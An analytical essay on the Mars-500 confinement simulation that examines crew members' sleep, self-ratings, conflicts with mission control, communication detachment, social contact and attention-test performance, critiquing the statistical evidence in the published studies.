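The average over all sixteen self-ratings was 55%, just below the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that counts as "substantial" by the convention the researchers follow. On average, therefore, which man filled in a form predicted his answers better than everything that changed from week to week, including the landing, the drills, the delays and the passage of time.

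Neither paper gives an ICC for sleep, but the 24 quarterly averages, four for each man, allow a similar comparison. About two-thirds of the variation among these averages comes from lasting differences between the men, about a sixth from the rise that the whole crew shared, and the remaining sixth from men changing by different amounts or in different directions. Averaging over 130 days removes ordinary night-to-night variation, so the two-thirds is not comparable with the 55% for the ratings. Still, the shared rise, which is the main evidence that confinement slows everyone, was small compared with the lasting differences between the men.

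In one respect, the sleep data do not fit well with the claim that the differences between the men appeared early and persisted. In the first quarter, *e* slept the least, at 6.61 hours a day, and *f* slept the second least. By the last quarter, *e* was sleeping within two minutes a day of *b* and *d*, while *f* was sleeping almost an hour and a half less than *e*. Someone who ranked the men after 130 days would have worried most about *e*'s sleep, which went on to increase more than anyone else's.

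### What a high correlation can hide

A steady difference between two men may not reflect a difference in how they react to confinement. People also differ in vigour, cheerfulness and hours of sleep at home, and they would bring those differences into the mission. The ICC counts such differences in full. It also falls when a man declines during the mission, the effect one would most like to detect, because his decline adds to the variation within himself. Comparing each man with his own normal state would avoid the problem, but Basner and colleagues had little access to the crew before and after the mission and could not say what that state was.

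Repeating the confinement would be a better test. Sleep researchers have run this kind of test with sleep loss. In *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures*, participants stayed awake for at least 26 hours on each of two visits. Those whose attention lapsed most on the first visit tended to lapse most on the second, with an intraclass correlation of 0.79. Self-rated sleepiness was less consistent, at 0.58. *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss* extends the result to intervals of months and years, and to repeated periods of short sleep as well as whole nights without sleep.

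These experiments show that people can differ reliably in how a hardship affects them, which makes it more plausible that they also differ reliably in how long confinement affects them. The experiments cannot show this for the six Mars-500 men, because each man went through the 520 days only once.

The men's jobs may also have caused steady differences between them. Each man kept his role throughout, so an ICC cannot separate the effect of a lasting temperament from that of a lasting job. Basner and colleagues state that the differences in sleep and activity were unrelated to the men's roles, responsibilities or workload ratings. They did not publish the roles, so readers cannot check the claim about them. The claim about workload is a little surprising, since *f*, who slept worst, gave the highest average workload rating (50.3) and *d*, who slept best by his own account, gave the lowest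 (18.5). Perhaps the same work feels heavier to a tired man.

A third difficulty is that some people tend to mark the ends of a rating scale and others the middle, whatever the question. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* summarises research that found these habits to be stable over time and to carry over from one trait to another. Suppose two men feel equally tired every week, but one always marks the line near 10 and the other near 40. The ICC would be close to 1 even though the men were equally tired.

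There are signs of this in Mars-500. On mental fatigue, the measure with the highest ICC, *a*, *b* and *d* averaged 0.8, 1.5 and 1.0, while *c*, *e* and *f* averaged 31.8, 44.1 and 40.0. On all eight of the marked lines, from happiness to workload, *a*, *b* and *d* each had a lower average than any of the other three. It would be odd if the men had really divided into the same two groups on eight different matters, so the split looks at least partly like a difference in how they marked the lines.

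But a habit of marking the same spot can't be the whole explanation, because the workload ratings had an ICC of only 0.21. Most of their variation came from individual men changing their answers, so the men did move the mark when rating their workload. Crewmember *a*, who almost never reported stress, moved it a great deal. If he had a habit, it was probably one of not reporting unpleasant feelings. Crewmember *f*'s sleep ratings also agree with the data from his wrist sensor, which habits of answering couldn't affect.

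The ICC of 0.68 for the depression score has a simpler weakness. It mostly reflects the difference between one man and the other five, rather than a range of moods across the crew. Three men marked none of the 20 items in any of the 74 weeks, *d* and *f* averaged half a point or less on the scale from 0 to 100, and *e* averaged 12.1.

### Whether two men coped well

Basner and colleagues report that, across all their measures, two of the six men, *c* and *d*, showed neither disturbed behaviour nor psychological distress, and that these were the only two who suffered no changes in the length, timing or quality of their sleep. This might suggest that two men coped well and four did not.

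The label "no changes" fits nearly everything recorded about *d*. But his sleep lengthened by 23 minutes a day between the first and last quarters, slightly more than *f*'s shortened, so the label is true only if it means no harmful changes.

The results for *c* are harder to interpret. His average tiredness was 41.8, almost the same as the 42.3 of *f*, the man with chronic insomnia, and a difference that small could easily be chance. He rated his stress at 21.5, while *a*, *b* and *d* all rated theirs close to zero. Yet he had the highest vigour of the crew on the weekly list of adjectives.

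The adjectives also included a separate fatigue scale, on which *c* averaged 3.2 and *f* only 1.4. So *f*, the sleepless man, appears as tired as *c* on the tiredness line but less tired on the adjectives. Timing may account for some of this, since the men filled in the adjectives only in the morning but marked the tiredness line in the evening as well. But *f* is unlikely to have felt rested even in the morning.

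The depression inventory adds to the doubt. It has items on tiredness and changes in sleep, but *c* marked neither in 74 weeks, despite his ratings on the tiredness line. Nor did *b*, whose sleep times kept shifting around the clock, or *a*, whose nap kept getting longer. A score of zero evidently did not mean that a man had nothing to report, and *e*, who had the lowest score for social desirability, may have stood out partly because he was more willing to report problems.

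The main differences between *c* and *f* are therefore in the evidence that did not depend on their opinions of themselves. *c* slept about 40 minutes longer a day and made far fewer errors of attention. But by that standard *a* and *b* have a good claim too, since both slept longer than *c* and they made the fewest errors. They count as disturbed because they slept at the wrong times for a crew on a fixed schedule, which is a serious fault in someone who has to dock a spacecraft at noon but a minor one in someone who can work whenever he is awake.

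This problem is familiar in research on sleep loss. *Genetic Markers of Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss in Adults* reports that numerous studies have found that people who hold up well on tests are not necessarily those who say they feel well, so whether a person counts as resilient depends on the measure. Basner's own counts differ. He told The Independent that "just one member of the crew" slept and moved in the way one would want in an astronaut, a description that fits *d*. His team's paper, which also considers mood, counts two. A count based only on alertness and the absence of reported depression would include *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

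## The view that the main strain lay between crew and mission control

Even if all six men coped well, they could still fall out with mission control. Vadim Gushin, Dmitry Shved and their colleagues at the institute in Moscow argue that long confinement chiefly damages this relationship. In their account, a crew that learns to manage alone tells mission control less, asks it for less and trusts it less. The controllers then know less about the crew's situation when they make decisions, which gives the crew more reason to distrust them. Better lighting and better crew selection would not fully solve such a problem, because part of it would lie with people outside the facility.

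### Conflicts on the weekly form

Another team, Basner and colleagues, collected the clearest numbers in favour of this view. On their weekly conflict questionnaire, the crew reported conflict with mission control 41 times and with a crewmate 8 times.

Each report is one man's form for one week, counted once whether he reported a current conflict, a recent one or both. The six men filled in 74 forms each, or 444 in total. The 41 reports of conflict with mission control therefore make up about 9% of the forms, and the 8 reports of conflict within the crew about 2%.

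The number of actual quarrels may have been quite different from the number of reports. A dispute that lasted a month could add four reports for every man who reported it, and a timetable change that annoyed the whole crew could add six in one week. But three separate arguments in one week would count once. A quarrel between two crewmates could count twice, since either man could report it, so the 8 reports may represent as few as four quarrels, or fewer if any continued into another week.

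The men reported conflict with mission control most often during the 30 days at Mars. Basner's team give 23 reports for the first half of the mission and 12 for the second. The other 6 of the 41 reports presumably belong to the month at Mars, which the researchers' graph sets apart. That is 2.8 reports per 30 days on the way out, 6 at Mars and 1.5 on the way back. The peak is so small that two men with a grievance lasting three weeks would be enough to produce it. The reports also didn't become more frequent as the communication delay grew, since the delay was longest during the return leg, when reports were least frequent.

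Two men made most of the reports. Crewmember *e*, who had symptoms of depression, made 51% of them, and *f*, who had insomnia, made 34%. It is unclear whether these percentages include conflicts with crewmates, so *e* reported conflict in 21 to 25 of his 74 weeks and *f* in 14 to 17. The other four men together reported it only six or seven times.

All six men dealt with the same mission control under the same delay, yet four of them reported hardly any trouble. The best evidence of strain between crew and mission control is therefore also evidence that the differences between the men mattered. Low mood and lost sleep may have made *e* and *f* quicker to take offence, but bad relations with the controllers may equally have worsened their mood and sleep. Workload explains the difference less well, because *c* rated his at 42.7, almost the same as *e*'s 43.2, and reported at most a handful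 of conflicts.

### Reading the crew's messages

Gushin's group studied the messages the men sent out, using content analysis, which turns speech or writing into counts. Coders split the messages into statements, each expressing one complete thought, and assign them to categories according to fixed rules. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) describes more than twenty categories. Some are practical, such as problems, requests and time. Others are ways of coping with stress. The group regards planning, humour and accepting responsibility as effective, and mistrust, confrontation, avoidance and sarcasm as ineffective. The researchers then track how often each category occurs during the mission.

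Unlike a questionnaire, this method doesn't require the men to admit to anything, because the researchers study messages the men would have sent anyway. But researchers can't tell from a count whether a complaint was a fair response to a bad instruction or came from bad temper. A drop in requests could also mean either that a man needs nothing or that he has given up asking.

In earlier simulations in Moscow, crew and controllers had talked by telephone at fixed times. The 520-day crew had no telephone from day 35 to day 490, according to *Crew-MC interaction during communication delay in MARS-500* (Gushin, Shved and colleagues, 2012), though Basner's timeline puts the changes in communication between days 54 and 470. Software delayed every written message, including personal email. At the longest delay, about 12 minutes each way, an answer took at least 24 minutes.

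To make up for this, the organisers suggested that both sides record video messages with their laptop webcams. These were faster than writing, and a man could hold up a piece of equipment instead of describing it. Crew and controllers came to settle all important questions about supplies, schedules and experiments by video, and used text mainly to confirm what they had agreed. The men preferred email for writing to their families, as it was more private and didn't need a quick reply.

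Video also conveyed feelings better than text, and Gushin and colleagues report that the men used it to express negative emotions. This makes it harder to compare Mars-500 with earlier simulations, because a man talking to a camera may voice irritation he would have left out of a typed report. An increase in angry statements could therefore come partly from the new medium.

In a 2013 paper that Basner's team summarise, Shved and colleagues found that communication with mission control increased during the simulated landing, as did the number of negative and critical statements. This agrees with the conflict questionnaire. But more messages will contain more statements of most kinds, so the increase in criticism points to worse relations only if criticism grew faster than communication overall.

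Hard work may be enough to produce such a pattern. *The main phenomena of space crews' communication as a rationale* (Supolkina, Shved and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 165,000 statements by Russian cosmonauts on 15 missions to the International Space Station, where conversation with the ground is almost immediate. On days of intensive work, each cosmonaut made 14.84 categorised statements on average, compared with 6.34 on ordinary days. Confrontational statements rose from 0.13 to 0.59, so their share of the total roughly doubled. The month at Mars was the most eventful of the 520-day run, so one would expect some extra friction even if the crew and mission control had a healthy relationship.

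The claim about lasting damage rests on a report by Supolkina's team that the Mars-500 crew gradually told mission control less about their needs and problems and made more decisions by themselves. The team explain how this could reinforce itself. A crew member who is unsure about something can't get his opinion confirmed at once, so he acts on a guess about what the controllers think. The controllers, who have heard less from him, also act on guesses. Each side then finds the other's decisions badly informed, grows less satisfied with the exchange and contributes less to the next one. This pattern is known as closing the communication channel.

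The mechanism is plausible and requires no ill will, though its extent is less clear. Supolkina and colleagues write that the crew's silence sometimes prevented mission control from making effective decisions, but they describe the process in general terms and give no message counts for Mars-500. They also acknowledge that the sample was too small and that a follow-up was needed.

### A week of silence

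On 18 April 2011, day 320 of the mission, the organisers cut off nearly all contact for a week and gave a solar storm as the cause. The crew lost text and video messages, personal letters, news and the telemedicine system, according to ESA's *Total isolation for Mars500* (2011). Only the emergency line and the safety cameras stayed on. Gushin's team call this a sudden breakdown, but ESA reported that the crew knew about it in advance, unlike the power failure earlier in the mission.

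During the blackout the men planned their own days. ESA reported that they organised themselves very well and compared the week to a holiday from the usual tight control. ESA was writing for the public about its own project, so its account may be a little too positive. Diego Urbina, one of ESA's two crewmembers, tweeted afterwards, "What if we came back online and there was no one outside?" He added that he wouldn't advise 500 days of it.

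The mission timeline also lists a one-week crew autonomy drill starting on day 327, the day the blackout should have ended. Either the men had two weeks of independence in a row, or the sources date the same week differently.

Supolkina's team, by contrast, saw the mistrust and the loss of contact especially during and after the complete loss of communication. Both accounts could be right, since people who have enjoyed a week without instructions may resent getting them again. In that case, the resentment would be a reaction to renewed control rather than to isolation. The weekly forms show no obvious crisis, as the men reported conflict with mission control about half as often on the way back from Mars as on the way out.

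However, less conflict could mean either that relations had improved or that the men had stopped caring enough about mission control to argue with it. A theory that can treat both more and less conflict as signs of damage is hard to test by counting conflicts. Testing it requires some measure of whether the crew still took advice, such as the share of recommendations they followed.

### Detachment and the SIRIUS simulations

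Supolkina's team interpret the change in Mars-500 as detachment, in which a crew grows more independent of mission control, contacts it less and gives less weight to its advice. They take the idea from the space psychologists Nick Kanas and Dietrich Manzey. On a distant flight, growing autonomy and losing sight of Earth could lower a crew's mood and activity and encourage groupthink, in which a close group stops questioning its shared opinions. The crew might then resist recommendations and decide by its own knowledge, values and priorities. The men in Moscow had no view of Earth to lose, so only autonomy could have affected them in this way.

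The institute looked for detachment again in SIRIUS, a series of simulated flights to the Moon in the same chambers, with crews of three women and three men. One run lasted 17 days in 2017 and another 120 days in 2019. Supolkina's team conclude that SIRIUS confirmed the detachment seen in Mars-500. Almost all the evidence comes from the longer run because, as they acknowledge, 17 days was rather short to show how communication changes over time.

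In the first and last ten days of the 120-day run, the crew could telephone mission control without delay. They made 320 calls totalling 11 hours in the first ten days, and 34 calls totalling 1 hour and 17 minutes in the last ten. For most of the time between, messages took five minutes each way. The crew sent 200 video messages in the first week but 115 to 120 a week near the end, and they mentioned problems, requests and time less often. Contact rose temporarily during the simulated landing, as it had in Mars-500.

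The telephone figures are the most striking because the line was equally good both times, so the crew could have gone back to calling and mostly didn't. But new arrivals in any workplace ask a lot of questions in their first ten days. Supolkina's team itself suggests that the crew had mastered the equipment and procedures, needed less advice, and had adapted well enough to need less outside stimulation.

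SIRIUS repeated the fall in contact, but it is much weaker evidence that the crew came to disregard advice, since people who need less help also ask for less. The crew as a group did not grow angrier either. Anger became significantly less common over time in three of the six people and more common in one, according to software that classified facial expressions in their video messages.

The repetition is also not fully independent, because the same institute ran both projects in the same facility and the same research group analysed the messages with similar methods. *Dynamics of the Crew-MCC Communication in Isolation Studies of 120- and 240-Day* (Supolkina, Shved and colleagues, 2024), a later comparison with a 240-day run, found that a crew's training and cohesion influenced its communication with mission control, as did the length of the mission.

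### More freedom in the 105-day run

The 105-day run of 2009 came closer to testing the effects of independence. For the first ten weeks, mission control scheduled the crew's work and talked to them in real time. For the last five weeks, the crew planned and revised their own work, with a 40-minute communication delay. Kanas, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *High versus Low Crewmember Autonomy during a 105-day Mars Simulation Mission*, gave weekly questionnaires to the six crewmembers and to 18 people in mission control.

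The crew liked the change and reported better mood and more self-direction. They achieved the mission's goals, and the researchers found no adverse effects. Mission control staff, however, reported more anxiety and more confusion about their roles. This suggests that an arrangement that relieves the people inside can also trouble those outside, which the researchers would have missed if they had questioned only the crew.

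The average again hides differences within the crew. The four Russians rated their work performance higher under autonomy, while the two Europeans rated theirs lower on all four measures. The Europeans' mood also worsened, while the Russians' stayed the same or improved slightly. Work pressure rose more for the Russians, though. With only two Europeans, nobody can tell whether nationality contributed to these differences, and Larson (2019) notes that the small sample and the cultural differences kept the researchers from isolating the effect of autonomy.

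The design has other weaknesses. The free period always came last, when the men knew their work best and would soon go home. Mission control also restricted new supplies during this period. The crew gained the right to plan their own work when the delay began, and these two changes could easily have opposite effects.

Studies of delay alone suggest that it harms crews. Larson describes an experiment on the Space Station in which a delay of 50 seconds each way, imposed for parts of a 166-day mission, reduced a three-person crew's well-being and the quality of communication. According to NASA's summary of *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, delays of 50 seconds or more have harmed team cohesion and performance. The Mars-500 crew had a far longer delay but a better mood, so perhaps their freedom outweighed the harm from the delay. A delay of under a minute may also be especially irritating,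 because people keep trying to hold a conversation.

In *Some psychophysiological and behavioral aspects of adaptation to simulated autonomous Mission* (2010), Gushin, Shved and colleagues used software to count words and phrases in the same crew's written reports that expressed needs, activity, negation and attempts to influence others. They also measured cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, in the men's urine twice a week. Crews in three earlier simulations had written intensively and emotionally at first, then less and with less feeling. The 105-day crew did the same until the autonomous period began.

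After that, two of the men wrote longer reports with more statements about their needs, and their mood improved while their cortisol stayed comparatively low. Two others wrote shorter reports and mentioned their needs less, while their mood and activity declined and their cortisol rose. For these two, writing less looks like a sign of distress. But other men wrote more under the same conditions, which would be surprising if autonomy alone made crews communicate less with mission control.

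Kanas also reviews his group's wider series of simulations in *Increased Crewmember Autonomy during Long-duration Space Missions* (2011). He concludes that the results generally support high autonomy as safe and feasible, and calls for larger samples.

### Why the complaints may have gone outward

Space psychologists have long suspected that crewmembers who are irritated with one another, or worn out, take it out on mission control because they can't risk a fight with the people they live with. Supolkina's team cite signs of this displaced anger among astronauts and in a simulation in Hawaii. In Mars-500, it would explain the ratio of 41 to 8 even if nothing was especially wrong between the crew and mission control.

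Twice a month, the crews of the 105-day and 520-day runs rated their communication with each other and with mission control. Gushin, Vinokhodova and colleagues (2014), in *Interpersonal perception and communication of the ISS crew with Mission Control Center*, report that contact with mission control was much less intense and of much lower quality than contact within the crew, and that attitudes to mission control changed at the same time as relations within the crew worsened. This timing is what one would expect if tension within the crew affected how its members saw mission control. It fits less well with the idea that complaining to the controllers kept the peace among the crew. A hard week could also have worsened both relationships at once, and Gushin and colleagues say that the connection needs more study.

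The controllers may also have deserved some of the criticism. Supolkina's team cite research in which astronauts found mission control overbearing, and write that returning crews sometimes admit to avoiding communication sessions that felt paternalistic. On the Space Station, some confrontations began when cosmonauts thought mission control was wasting their time and made counterproposals. In the 120-day SIRIUS run, mission control sent the crew 1,035 text messages, mostly formal instructions, and received 145. If this style of management causes the friction, training the controllers should reduce it. Supolkina and colleagues recommend that the crew usually choose the topic of a conversation, and that controllers offer information before demanding it and avoid criticism. Basner's team also want controllers to take a greater part in pre-mission training.

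Independence may also be healthy. According to Supolkina's team, the Mars-500 crew made more decisions alone after discovering that they could solve problems without harming the mission. Any real crew near Mars would have to do this, and a space agency should presumably be pleased if they did. The agency would have to worry if a crew stopped mentioning problems it could not solve. The published descriptions of Mars-500 don't distinguish solving problems alone from hiding unsolved ones well enough to tell how much of each there was.

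The drop in contact may have had little to do with mission control. The men moved less and rested more as the months passed, so they might have written fewer messages no matter who received them. Supolkina's team suggest something similar when they list asthenia, a state of nervous exhaustion, among the possible causes of detachment.

Finally, the men may have been unwilling to report quarrels with people they lived with. Reporting a conflict with one of five companions feels more like a betrayal than complaining about a controller outside, even on a form that doesn't ask for the companion's name. This could have lowered the figure of 8 without affecting the 41. General reluctance to admit to problems can't be the full explanation, though. Crewmember *f* made a third of the conflict reports despite having one of the two highest scores for social desirability, 81 out of 100. Crewmember *e*,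 who had the lowest score, 25, made half of them.

Whatever the true number of conflicts, the crew never openly fell out, and Basner's team found no serious unresolved ones in their interviews after the mission. In the earlier 240-day simulation at the same institute, however, one participant left on day 63, probably because of a conflict between crewmembers at a New Year's party. That crew had not trained together. The low rate of conflict inside the Mars-500 facility may therefore reflect how the organisers prepared the crew, and it would be rash to assume that long confinement generally does little harm to relations among those confined.

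### The controllers' side

Researchers studied the controllers far less than the crew. Basner's team gave the conflict form only to the crew, so there is no count of how often the controllers thought the two groups were in conflict. The controllers might have regarded some of the 41 conflicts the crew reported as routine disagreements, or remembered conflicts that no crewmember reported.

In *Person autonomy of crew members in extreme confinement*, Van Baarsen, Vinokhodova and Ferlazzo (2012) collected mission control's ratings of the crew's well-being, motivation and freedom of choice to compare them with the crew's own ratings. They expected the two to rise and fall together. A gap that widened over the months would be good evidence that the channel between crew and ground was closing, because it would mean the controllers were losing track of how the crew felt. The same project had already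 found that seven months of isolation did not generally reduce a crew's motivation or sense of acting freely.

Even such a comparison treats the controllers mainly as observers of the crew. The nearest thing to a record of the controllers' own strain is the set of answers from the 18 people questioned in the 105-day run. They became more anxious when the crew gained more control, even though the crew were in better spirits and still got the work done.

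## Did the crew members withdraw from one another?

Radio sensors showed that the six men spent less time close to each other as the mission went on, and gatherings of three or four became rarer. The crew's contact with mission control also fell. Both declines may have been part of a general withdrawal from other people, or they may have had causes unrelated to how the men felt about anyone.

Torpor could explain why the men met less often, since men who rest more see less of each other even if they get on well. Mismatched sleep could also explain it, because *b* lived on a 25-hour day and *a* took long naps. Or the men may have withdrawn socially, choosing to be alone when they could have had company. Torpor should reduce contact among all six, while mismatched sleep should mostly affect pairs that include *a* or *b*. Only withdrawal would lead two men who keep ordinary hours and are as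 active as ever to spend less of their free time together.

### Time spent together

Johannes and colleagues based their measure on the work of Jacob Moreno, who mapped groups by asking members whom they would choose as companions. Moreno calculated a group's cohesion by dividing the number of mutual choices by the number of possible pairs. Johannes's team replaced choices with time, and called the result the crew relation time index:

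CRTI = (time together, added up over all pairs) ÷ (*T* × 15)

Here *T* is the length of the recording and 15 is the number of pairs among six men. The index would be 1 if all six stayed within range of each other all day, and 0 if no two ever came within range.

Suppose the sensors run for 11 hours. If *c* and *d* spend three hours together and nobody else meets, the index is 3 ÷ 165, or about 0.02. If all six men sit together for those three hours, it is 45 ÷ 165, or 0.27. One gathering of the whole crew counts as much as fifteen equally long meetings between two men. If the crew stopped lingering over lunch, the index would drop sharply even if the men all stayed friends.

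The index declined moderately over the mission (p = 0.001, R² = 0.14). A straight downward line accounts for 14% of the variation between days, and the rest consists of ups and downs around that line. The slope the team report, −0.376, is the negative square root of R², so it is evidently standardised, and we can't use it to work out how many minutes of company the men lost.

On day 470, when the communication delay ended, the index reached its lowest point in more than 100 days. It then rose, as the team's model had predicted, though the forecast was close for only three or four days. Some recovery would be expected after any unusually low day, but the rise suggests that the crew had not drifted apart permanently.

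Johannes's team note that the decline is consistent with the fall in movement that Basner's group found. It is, but the sensors stopped recording at about 20:30 and so missed the hours that matter most for this question. On the one day the team checked against video, the crew's socialising began in the afternoon and was still increasing when the recording stopped. If the men gradually moved their socialising to later in the evening, the index would fall even if they spent as much time together as before.

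### Pairs and larger groups

The men mostly interacted in pairs. Some pairs recurred throughout the mission, though none was constant. Groups of three or four were much rarer and occurred mainly in the first half.

The crew's apparent breakup into pairs could have happened without anyone preferring smaller groups. Suppose each man becomes 10% less available for company, independently of the others. Meetings of two then fall to 81% of their former level (0.9 × 0.9), meetings of three to 73% and meetings of four to 66%. Torpor or longer naps would therefore reduce the larger gatherings most.

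The crew split into two groups of three around the landing, but the split was too short to explain the difference between the two halves of the mission.

### Asleep while the others were awake

Basner and colleagues used the men's wrist recordings to count the minutes when one man was the only one asleep, or the only one up and active. These periods added up to 20.1% of the mission for *a* and *b* combined, or nearly five hours a day between them. The count probably understates how much company they missed, because it leaves out times when *a* and *b* were both asleep while the others were awake.

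Nine of the 15 pairs include *a* or *b*, so mismatched sleep very likely kept the overall level of contact down, but it is less clear that it made contact decline over time. Crewmember *b*'s sleep schedule realigned with the others' about every 24 days, which should make contact rise and fall rather than decline steadily. Crewmember *a*'s lengthening naps could better explain a decline, but he belongs to only five of the pairs.

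If *b*'s sleep had a large effect, the index should show a cycle of about 24 days. Tafforin (2012), in *The Mars-500 crew in daily life activities*, reported that the crew's behaviour changed in cycles, which she regarded as a normal part of adapting. But many other things in the facility recurred, including the working week and the monthly experiments, so a cycle would be evidence of *b*'s effect only if it lasted about 24 days.

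A better test would use only the six pairs that leave out *a* and *b*, and only the minutes when both men in a pair were awake and active. If contact still fell, neither sleep nor rest could be the full explanation. Johannes's team had the necessary data and had matched the clocks of the two sets of sensors day by day. But they used the combined data to check their sensors against questionnaires, and the decline they published covers the whole crew, whether active or not.

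### Whom the men named

On the second day after the hatch opened, Basner's team asked each man to name the two crewmates he had communicated with most. The men named *c* and *d* most often. Nobody named *a*, and only one man named *f*.

Basner and colleagues think sleeping at odd hours was probably one reason the others named *a* and *b* less often. But the men also named *e* and *f*, who kept ordinary hours, less often than *c* and *d*. *E* and *f* had the lowest vigour ratings and reported most of the conflicts, so they may have kept to themselves, or the others may have found them harder to be around. A social explanation therefore fits *e* and *f* better than sleep timing does.

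The question was a crude measure, though. Six men giving two names each produce only 12 answers, and a man who was everyone's third choice would not be named at all. Each man also had to sum up 17 months in one reply, so the answers show who was central to the crew but not whether anyone became less central over time.

From the sensor data, which use the same letters, Johannes and colleagues give *a* and *d*, along with *c* and *d*, as examples of pairs with relatively strong contact. So although nobody named *a*, he was often within a few metres of *d*, one of the two men named most. Evidently *a*'s naps had not cut him off from the others altogether.

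Two men can work side by side without saying much, so being near someone is not the same as being counted as company. It may also be that *a* and *d* talked a good deal but *d* talked even more with two others. The sensor team illustrate these relationships with graphs of single days, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

*b* and *c* had relatively little contact, as one would expect, since *b* often slept during the day. But *d* and *e* also had little contact, although both slept at night and *d* was the most active man on board. Neither general lethargy nor mismatched sleep explains this well. Low mood in *e* or jobs that kept the two apart might explain it.

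### Preferred companions

The monthly questionnaire, in which each man chose companions for the next mission and the next holiday, gives a more regular check. Johannes's team used sensor data from the three days before each questionnaire and the three days after. They gave two points to the crewmate with whom a man had spent the most time, one point to the next and none to the rest, then compared these scores with his stated choices.

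The men tended to spend time with the people they said they preferred. Of 152 correlations, 37 were significant, when chance alone would produce about eight. This pattern appeared only when the team restricted the data to afternoons and to periods when the men were active. The restriction makes sense because the work schedule largely determined who met whom in the morning, but the result deserves less confidence than one that held across all the data.

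Over the whole mission, the choices did not follow the index. The team suggest that the men's preferences changed too slowly to match it, if they changed at all. This is some evidence against withdrawal, since men who were turning away from their companions would probably have changed their answers. But the questionnaire asked for a first and a second choice, which a man could still give if he had grown tired of everyone.

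### Breakfast on video

Carole Tafforin's breakfast videos recorded what the men did when they were together. Breakfast is useful for this because even *b* came to it. Tafforin works in human ethology, which studies people by counting what they visibly do. She counted the men's interactions, their smiles, and what she calls collateral acts, such as scratching one's head for no apparent reason. She treats these acts as signs of stress.

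The sensor index correlated at 0.32 with the number of interactions at breakfast and at 0.23 with their duration. The first correlation means that the two measures share about 10% of their variation. Johannes and colleagues give higher values, 0.45 to 0.66, in the summary of their paper, but these do not appear in the detailed results. Longer interaction at breakfast went with slightly more time near others for *a*, *c* and *d*, but the two were unrelated for *b*, *e* and *f*.

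This modest agreement is less certain than it appears. The team filled in values for the days between breakfasts, which turned about 35 observations into several hundred and made the result look highly significant. With 35 independent breakfasts, a correlation of 0.32 would just miss the usual threshold for significance. The two methods also never covered the same hours, because the men put on their sensors after breakfast.

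Tafforin (2012) found a fairly narrow range of behaviour at these breakfasts and in monthly group discussions. The men mostly made movements of their own or looked at each other, with many collateral acts. They also used a common non-native language slightly more. That is hard to reconcile with a general withdrawal from one another, though they may simply have become more fluent.

*Confinement vs. Isolation as Analogue Environments for Mars Missions* (Tafforin, 2015) compared the Mars-500 crew with six men on the schooner *Tara*, which drifted through the Arctic ice for 507 days. Tafforin analysed ten meals from each group, all from the first 145 days of observation. The Mars-500 crew performed more acts per minute (4.6 against 3.0), but they spent about twice as long as the *Tara* group on actions of their own and less time looking at one another. They also showed more collateral acts, while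 smiles and laughter were about equally frequent in both groups.

Tafforin concludes that confinement is more stressful than isolation and that isolation strengthens social ties. Her comparison is too weak to support these conclusions. She filmed the sailors at their evening meal but the Mars-500 crew at breakfast, because she was not authorised to film in Moscow in the evening, and most people are less sociable at eight in the morning than at supper. Four of the six sailors were also French, so most of them shared a first language. Since the recordings stop at day 145, they cannot show whether the Mars-500 crew grew apart later.

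Tafforin's *A Diversity–Distraction–Dependency System as a Positive Human Factor in Crews' Interplanetary Missions* (2024) compares breakfasts across three crews in the same facility. Facial expressions such as smiles made up 18% of the Mars-500 crew's recorded behaviour, compared with 26% for the 120-day SIRIUS crew and 24% for the 240-day crew. Collateral acts, a sign of stress, made up 13%, 10% and 7% respectively. Tafforin attributes the differences to the length of Mars-500 and to its all-male crew. Length alone does not explain the figures well, since the 240-day crew showed fewer signs of stress than the 120-day crew.

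In the 240-day run, Tafforin filmed the crew's free time from 20:30 to 21:30 on six evenings, spaced 40 days apart. On day 120, the five people on board had almost none of their crewmates in view. On day 200, they were all together, celebrating a birthday. A crew can evidently scatter mid-mission and gather again later, but the birthday also shows how much a single evening can affect such a record. No comparable recordings exist for the evenings of Mars-500, when withdrawal would have been easiest to see.

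### Anxiety and distance

The best support for social withdrawal comes from studies that combined behaviour with psychological tests. *Correlation of etho-social and psycho-social data from "Mars-500" interplanetary simulation* (Tafforin, Vinokhodova and colleagues, 2015) compared the videos with the questionnaires on companions and the Lüscher test, which infers anxiety from colour preferences. Greater anxiety went with less talking and lower popularity as a leisure companion. Men who were popular at work or at leisure talked more and showed more facial expressions.

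These results suggest that some of the men withdrew, not the whole crew. They don't establish whether the anxiety or the withdrawal came first, because anxiety can make a man quiet and being left out can make him anxious. The Lüscher test is also a disputed measure of anxiety, and in a crew of six, one or two unusual men can produce a strong correlation.

The men told Dinges that they wanted privacy, which suggests a milder kind of withdrawal. Anyone living so close to five colleagues might want privacy without liking them any less.

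Gushin and colleagues measured more directly how the men regarded each other. In a monthly computer test, each man rated his crewmates, the mission control staff and himself on qualities he had chosen. Software then calculated how similar these people seemed to him, which the researchers treat as a measure of psychological closeness. As the crew's view of mission control worsened, there were negative changes within the crew too. Sleep or lethargy alone can't easily explain these changes, because a tired man can still feel close to his friends. But men who rarely see each other, for whatever reason, may come to feel less close, so reduced contact could have caused the loss of closeness as easily as resulted from it.

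## Did thinking, emotion or values change?

The crew's average performance on the weekly attention test improved, even though the men moved less, slept more and saw less of each other. But that test measures alertness. Researchers collected less evidence about the men's emotions and values, and very little about how well they reasoned.

### The attention test

As the mission went on, the crew responded faster on the PVT-B, the three-minute reaction-time test, and had fewer lapses of attention (p < 0.0001 for both). Most of the improvement came in the second half, when the men were sleeping more, and Basner and colleagues think the extra sleep probably helped. But false starts were more frequent in the third quarter than in the first, largely because of crewmember *f*.

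The table gives each man's average number of errors per test, counting lapses and false starts together, and his total over 148 tests.

| Man | First quarter | Second | Third | Last | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 69 |
| *b* | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 54 |
| *c* | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 96 |
| *d* | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 119 |
| *e* | 1.17 | 2.18 | 1.14 | 0.84 | 198 |
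| *f* | 4.78 | 6.11 | 6.39 | 5.03 | 828 |

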